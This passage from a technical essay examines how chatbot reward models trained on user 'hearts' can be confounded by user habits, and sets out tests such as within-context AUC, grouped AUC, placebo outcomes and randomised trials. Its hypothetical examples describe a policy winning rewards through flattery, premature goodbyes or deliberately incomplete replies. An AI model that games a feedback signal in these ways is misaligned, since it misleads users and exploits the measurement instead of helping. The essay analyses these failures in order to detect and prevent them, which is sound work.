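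The company then has to wait nine hours for the slow model's outcome. By then the policy may have changed, which would make the data out of date. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor expects longer tasks to make feedback "less frequent but also crisper". Users will judge a complete piece of work instead of a single edit, so each outcome should be better evidence of whether the work was good.

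The company could count all the hearts a user gives over the next day instead of only the heart on one response. Suppose an ordinary reply gets 1 heart per thousand and leads on average to three more replies that each get hearts at the same rate. A goodbye gets 2 per thousand and ends the chat. The goodbye scores twice as high as the ordinary reply if the company counts only the heart on each response, but half as high over the whole day, with 2 hearts per thousand compared to 4.

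This removes the reward for ending chats early but creates one for prolonging them. A reply that leaves out half of the answer could now win the comparison because the user has to keep asking. Hearts on later replies also add noise, because most have little to do with the response being compared. A fixed window gives each response equal follow-up, but the company still has to choose an outcome that users would want it to increase.

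### Measuring a later outcome for every response

A fixed window doesn't help if the response raises the signal without helping the user. Suppose a flattering reply to a request for advice gets a heart 16% of the time and an honest one 10%, but the honest reply solves the problem for 60% of users and the flattering one for 50%. In a group with one of each, the flattering reply would have an average advantage of +3 points if the reward were based on hearts, but −5 points if it were based on asking users a week later whether the advice worked.

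Asking users a follow-up question later gives a fair comparison only if the company gets an answer for every response, or for every response in a random sample it chose before seeing any reactions. If satisfied users are more likely to answer after an honest response than after a flattering one, the missing answers still distort the comparison. The company could instead run tests on a random sample of code or have experts check a random sample of responses, since neither depends on users answering.

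Detecting effects on later outcomes also requires far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between heart rates of 10% and 16%, the company needs about 500 responses of each kind. A single reply probably has a much smaller effect on whether someone comes back the next day. If 40% of users normally return and the reply changes that by 0.1 percentage points, the company needs about 3.8 million users for each kind of response. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. A return visit is also ambiguous, since some users come back only because the first answer failed.

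It takes less work to keep the immediate signal but limit what it can reward. Han and colleagues suggest training on predicted hearts only where predicted helpfulness is high, instead of adding the two scores together. They expect this to allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but block one mid-conversation, though they haven't tested it. The limit would be only as good as the helpfulness model, whose annotators may also prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

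## Testing whether user differences have been removed

A company that has tried to remove users' habits from its rewards can check the result with five tests. The first four mostly use existing logs, and the fifth is a live experiment, which costs the most.

### Predicting outcomes from context alone

The company trains two models on the same logs. One predicts the outcome from the context only, and the other also uses the response. The company then compares their accuracy on users who aren't in the training data. Han and colleagues tested their heart classifier on 5,000 conversations dated after its training data. Splitting by date keeps future information out of training, but some test users may also be in the training data.

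If seeing the response hardly helps, a reward model trained on these logs will get most of its accuracy from the context, as Nie and colleagues found with types of request. In the invented example of devoted and casual users, the two models would explain these shares of the variation in hearts:

| What counts as context | Context only | Context and response |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation without stored memory | 0% | 3.9% |
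| Conversation and stored memory | 10.8% | 10.8% |

The response adds nothing when the memory is included, which is correct because warmth has no effect in this example. Without the memory, the response seems to add 3.9%, but only because warmth is a clue to the type of user. The test therefore can't detect confounding by anything missing from the context, so the company should include everything the policy saw.

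A reward model may be useful even if the response contributes little to its predictions. If warmth added 4 percentage points to everyone's chance of a heart, seeing the response would explain only about 0.2% more of the variation, because a single heart depends mostly on chance. The company needs a test set large enough to distinguish such a small improvement from zero.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe a related check on a finished reward model. They regress the model's score for a response on that response's rating and on the rating of another response to the same prompt. If the other response's rating helps predict the score, the score partly reflects something the two responses share. A company could run the same regression with hearts on a user's other responses. In the example, a heart on another response predicts the confounded model's score exactly as well as a heart on the response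 itself. But a model that has learned only a harmless user offset would show the same pattern.

Another quick check is to change the description of the user while keeping the response fixed. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) tried this with three reward models and found that their scores shifted, though not all in the same direction. Such a shift affects rankings only if it changes the gap between two responses' scores.

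### Pooled and within-context accuracy

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of a reward model's accuracy. It is the chance that a randomly chosen response with a heart scores higher than a randomly chosen response without one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The confounded reward model scores warm responses at 0.25 and plain ones at 0.10. In the pooled logs, 71.4% of the responses with hearts are warm, compared with 45.5% of those without. If we draw one response from each group, there are three possibilities:

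| Response with a heart | Response without a heart | Chance | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Plain | 0.714 × 0.545 = 39% | Right |
| Same style as the other | Same style as the other | 48% | Tie |
| Plain | Warm | 0.286 × 0.455 = 13% | Wrong |

The pooled AUC is 0.39 + 0.48 / 2 = 0.63. For a devoted user, warm responses make up 80% of responses with hearts and 80% of those without. When both responses come from this user, the reward model ranks 16% of pairs correctly, ranks 16% incorrectly, and ties on the other 68%, so the AUC is 0.16 + 0.68 / 2 = 0.50. The AUC is also 0.50 for a casual user, so the reward model does no better than guessing when both responses come from the same user.

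A large drop from pooled AUC to within-context AUC suggests that user differences remain. Pooled AUC can be higher for a model that is less informative about responses. A model that based its predictions only on the type of user would have a pooled AUC of 0.72, higher than the confounded model's 0.63, but a within-user AUC of 0.50.

This also means that accuracy figures from different studies aren't comparable unless the studies use the same kind of pair. Jiang and colleagues measured the 57% accuracy of AdLlama's reward model on pairs of texts for the same ad, while Han and colleagues measured the 85% accuracy of Meta's heart classifier on pairs of responses that could come from different users and prompts.

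Ideally, both responses in a pair go to the same user and answer the same prompt. In ordinary logs, a user's responses answer different prompts, so a model can score above 0.50 by recognising prompts that tend to get hearts. Centring the scores avoids this. The company can then regress hearts on the centred scores, and the slope should be 1 if the scores are predicted probabilities of a heart.

The slope can also show when an effect is exaggerated. AUC can't, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose warmth actually adds 4 points. Absolute outcome regression would then score warm responses 19 points higher than plain ones. The order is right, so the within-user AUC is above 0.50, but the slope is only 0.21 (4 / 19). The exaggeration matters when one response is warmer and another is better in some other way, such as accuracy.

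Within-context accuracy doesn't reveal faults in the outcome itself. If a goodbye earns a heart without helping the user, a model that favours goodbyes will score well on this measure. An average over users can also hide a group for whom the model ranks responses backwards, so the company should calculate accuracy separately for different types of user.

### Grouped AUC in advertising

Advertising teams at Alibaba had the same problem with models that predict clicks. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) reports that models with a better pooled AUC could perform worse in production, partly because pooled AUC ignores differences between users and between positions on the page. For example, some users never click on any ad.

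The team's solution was grouped AUC. It calculates AUC separately for each combination of user and ad position, then averages the results, giving more weight to groups with more impressions or clicks:

grouped AUC = Σ *w*g × AUCg / Σ *w*g

where *w*g is the weight of group *g*. Groups in which every ad or no ad got a click drop out, because they contain no pairs to compare.

*Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2017) used a version of grouped AUC that groups by user and weights by impressions. The paper cites earlier work showing that this measure tracks live advertising results more closely than pooled AUC. Its new model raised grouped AUC on Alibaba's data from 0.597 to 0.608 and increased the click-through rate by up to 10% in a live test lasting almost a month. A small gain in grouped AUC can therefore accompany a large commercial gain,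 but this comparison doesn't show how well pooled AUC would have predicted the same result.

Grouped AUC can exclude many users when the outcome is rare, as hearts are, because it only counts users with at least one response that got a heart and one that didn't. With ten responses per user, 97% of devoted users would meet this condition but only 40% of casual users would, so the measure would mostly reflect accuracy for devoted users.

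### Confidence in answers to the same question

The clearest evidence that pooled measures can mislead comes from research on language models' confidence in their answers. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question several times and rate their confidence in each answer, then took a vote weighted by confidence. The weighting helps only if correct answers get higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question.

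They give an example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If its confidence is 95% in every answer to an easy question and 5% in every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often its answers are right. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its pooled AUC would be 0.95. But the confidence scores are useless for choosing between answers to the same question, because those answers all get the same score. Question difficulty plays the same role here as a user's generosity with hearts.

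The researchers propose a measure called within-question discrimination, which is how often a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question, across all such pairs. They compared it with calibration error for four ways of measuring confidence, averaging over nine models and four sets of questions. The last column shows how much computation a weighted vote of ten answers saved compared with an ordinary vote of equal accuracy.

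| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Within-question discrimination | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability the model gives to "1" when asked if it is right | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated method was the least useful for voting, but ranking the four methods by within-question discrimination matched their order of usefulness for voting. Four methods are too few to establish how reliable this measure is. Still, the result shows that a team can choose the wrong method if it tests accuracy across questions and then uses the scores within one question.

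Taubenfeld's measure counts every pair equally, so questions with a more even mix of right and wrong answers have more influence on the result. With 30 answers, a question with 15 right and 15 wrong contributes 225 pairs, while one with a single right answer contributes 29. A company using this measure for hearts would need to choose whether to give equal weight to each pair, each context or each user.

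### A placebo test with earlier outcomes

A response can't affect hearts that the user gave before it, so if differences between responses predict those earlier hearts, the comparison isn't fair. Medical researchers call an outcome used this way a negative control outcome or placebo outcome.

In the example, 25% of users who get a warm response gave a heart to their previous response, compared with 10% of those who get a plain one. This 15-point gap is as large as warmth's apparent effect on the current response, so the whole effect could come from differences between users.

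After centring, the gap should disappear. To check this, the company regresses the earlier outcome on the centred score. A slope clearly different from zero suggests that user differences remain. For example, if the log leaves out the stored memory, centring on warmth brings back the false 15-point effect on earlier hearts.

Raw scores aren't suitable for this test. If warmth really helps and the policy writes warmly to devoted users more often, even a perfectly accurate reward model would give higher scores to responses for users who had given more hearts in the past.

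Passing the placebo test doesn't show that the reward model is right either. The confounded model would pass, because its centred scores depend on whether the policy produced a warm or a plain response, which is random within each context. Within-context accuracy reveals that model's error, and the placebo test checks whether the data used to measure that accuracy are fair.

The test also works for data like AdLlama's, where Facebook may show two texts to different people. Suppose keen viewers click on 5% of ads and everyone else clicks on 1%. If keen viewers make up 40% of one text's audience and 60% of the other's, the two audiences' past click rates would be 2.6% and 3.4%, which would reveal the imbalance.

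*Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* (Hottes, Skowronski and colleagues, 2011) reports a failed placebo test. The study followed about 140,000 older people in Manitoba in each of six years. During the flu season, people vaccinated that year and in both previous years had 23% lower odds of going to hospital with a respiratory illness than people who had consistently gone without the vaccine. But their odds were already 40% lower in the five weeks before that year's vaccination campaign began. People in better health were probably more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for age, illness and other recorded differences made the vaccine look even more effective, and none of the methods removed the bias.

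### Choosing a placebo outcome

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid placebo outcome. The response must not affect it, and it must be subject to the same sources of bias as the real outcome. A heart on an earlier response meets the second condition for bias from a user's general generosity, but not for bias from a good mood that began afterwards.

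The first condition requires accurate timestamps, because a user might scroll back and add a heart to an old message after reading a new one. For a similar reason, the placebo outcome in *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) is students' performance on a problem three items before they received tutoring, so that the tutoring couldn't affect it.

The placebo for a comparison within one person must also pick up biases that change over time (Trang, Bazelier and colleagues, 2026, *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*). Penicillin, for instance, can appear to cause blood clots when researchers compare the same patients on and off the drug, because the infections it treats also raise the risk of clots.

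A user's average hearts over the past year would be a poor placebo for comparing responses the chatbot gave that user at different times, because the average hardly changes. A heart on a recent message would be more informative about passing moods. The test is pointless for two answers shown side by side, since the user's history is the same for both.

The test can also pass because there is too little data. With 2,000 logged responses in the example, the centred estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a result of zero would not rule out a false effect as large as the real effects a company might hope to find. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 35,000 responses. Bots and colleagues add that two biases in opposite directions can cancel, and they recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result.

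They also warn that placebo outcomes are poor at detecting errors that shrink real effects, and a positive control may work better for these. A company could copy its logs, add hearts at random to raise the rate for warm responses by 4 points, and check that its method finds an increase of 4 points.

### Counting missing outcomes

The company next calculates how often it has an outcome for each kind of response. It can group responses by model version, length, style, reward score and whether they ended in an error. The counts must include responses that the training code later discarded.

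A difference in recording rates can come from the product or data processing. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists incorrect assignment and lost telemetry (usage data that never reaches the company) among the causes. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes that faulty data-cleaning code can selectively remove observations.

When the recording rates differ, the company can work out how much the missing outcomes could change the comparison. Suppose a code editor records outcomes for 90% of short edits and 98% of long ones, with success rates of 60% and 58% among the recorded outcomes. The true success rate for short edits would be 54% if all those with missing outcomes failed, and 64% if they all succeeded. For long edits, the range is 57% to 59%. The missing outcomes could therefore reverse the ranking, and the company should find out what happened to them before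 using the comparison.

Like Microsoft's check on user numbers, this test can pass unsound data. It is also of little use for hearts when the company counts silence as zero, because every response then has an outcome. In that case, the company can check whether some responses lead to fewer later messages, which would show that those responses are ending conversations.

### A randomised trial with a separate outcome

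Finally, the company randomly assigns users to the old policy or the newly trained one. In the example, the confounded reward model predicts that writing warmly to everyone would raise the rate of hearts from 17.5% to 25%. In a live trial, the rate would be 17.5% under both policies. With one response per user, the company would need about 500 users for each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted increase if it were real.

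Counting hearts is enough to catch this error, because both policies get the same mix of users. It wouldn't catch a policy that gets real hearts through flattery or goodbyes, so the company also needs to measure an outcome that wasn't used in training, such as whether a random sample of code passes tests or whether the advice worked a week later. The result is bad if the outcome used in training improves while the other stays the same or gets worse.

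The separate outcome has to be a good measure of benefit to the user. In AdLlama's randomised test, advertisers made more text variations, which Jiang and colleagues interpreted as a sign of greater satisfaction, but advertisers might also make more variations because none is quite right.

The trial measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the policies, so it can't show which bias caused a disappointing result. As with AdLlama, isolating the benefit of same-context comparison would require another policy trained on the same logs with absolute outcome regression. The company should also examine the results separately for each type of user.

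### Agreement across model versions

A reward model may still need all of these tests even if it has predicted past live results well. The average scores from Meta's heart classifier had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in heart rates across ten chatbot versions, and Han and colleagues conclude that the classifier is useful for deciding which versions to release. However, ranking versions by their average scores is a different task from ranking two responses for one user.

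Suppose ten chatbot versions answer 60%, 62%, and so on up to 78% of questions correctly, and each writes warmly in half of its responses. A correct answer raises the chance of a heart by 10 percentage points, and warmth has no effect. The reward model correctly adds 10 points for a correct answer but wrongly adds 15 for warmth. Because every version is equally warm, this error raises each version's average score by the same 7.5 points. The average scores and live heart rates therefore still have a correlation of 1.

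For an individual user, the same reward model scores a warm wrong answer 5 points above a plain correct one. Training would push the policy towards warm wrong answers over plain correct ones. This preference didn't show up in the correlation because the ten versions didn't differ in warmth.

Averaging also hides mistakes on individual prompts. Meta scored each version on the same 10,000 prompts, so errors that favour one version on some prompts and another version on others largely cancel. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, whereas a policy trained against the score can learn to produce whatever features raise the score more than they should.

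Han and colleagues found that the classifier seemed poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, despite the high correlation. They thought it was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

### Matching each bias to a test and a remedy

| Source of bias | Test that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model credits responses for users' habits | Within-context accuracy and the slope on centred scores | Train on same-context pairs or centred features |
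| The log leaves out memory or hidden routing | Placebo test on centred scores | Record the full context and resample from the model that replied |
| Different people see each response | Placebo test on the audiences' past behaviour | Assign responses to people at random |
| Users react in opposite directions | Within-context accuracy for each type of user | Estimate separate effects or choose explicit weights for an average |
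| Some responses lose their outcomes | Recording rate for each kind of response | Count known failures and follow up a random sample of the rest |
| A response raises the signal without helping | Randomised trial with an outcome not used in training | Reward a later or more direct measure of benefit |
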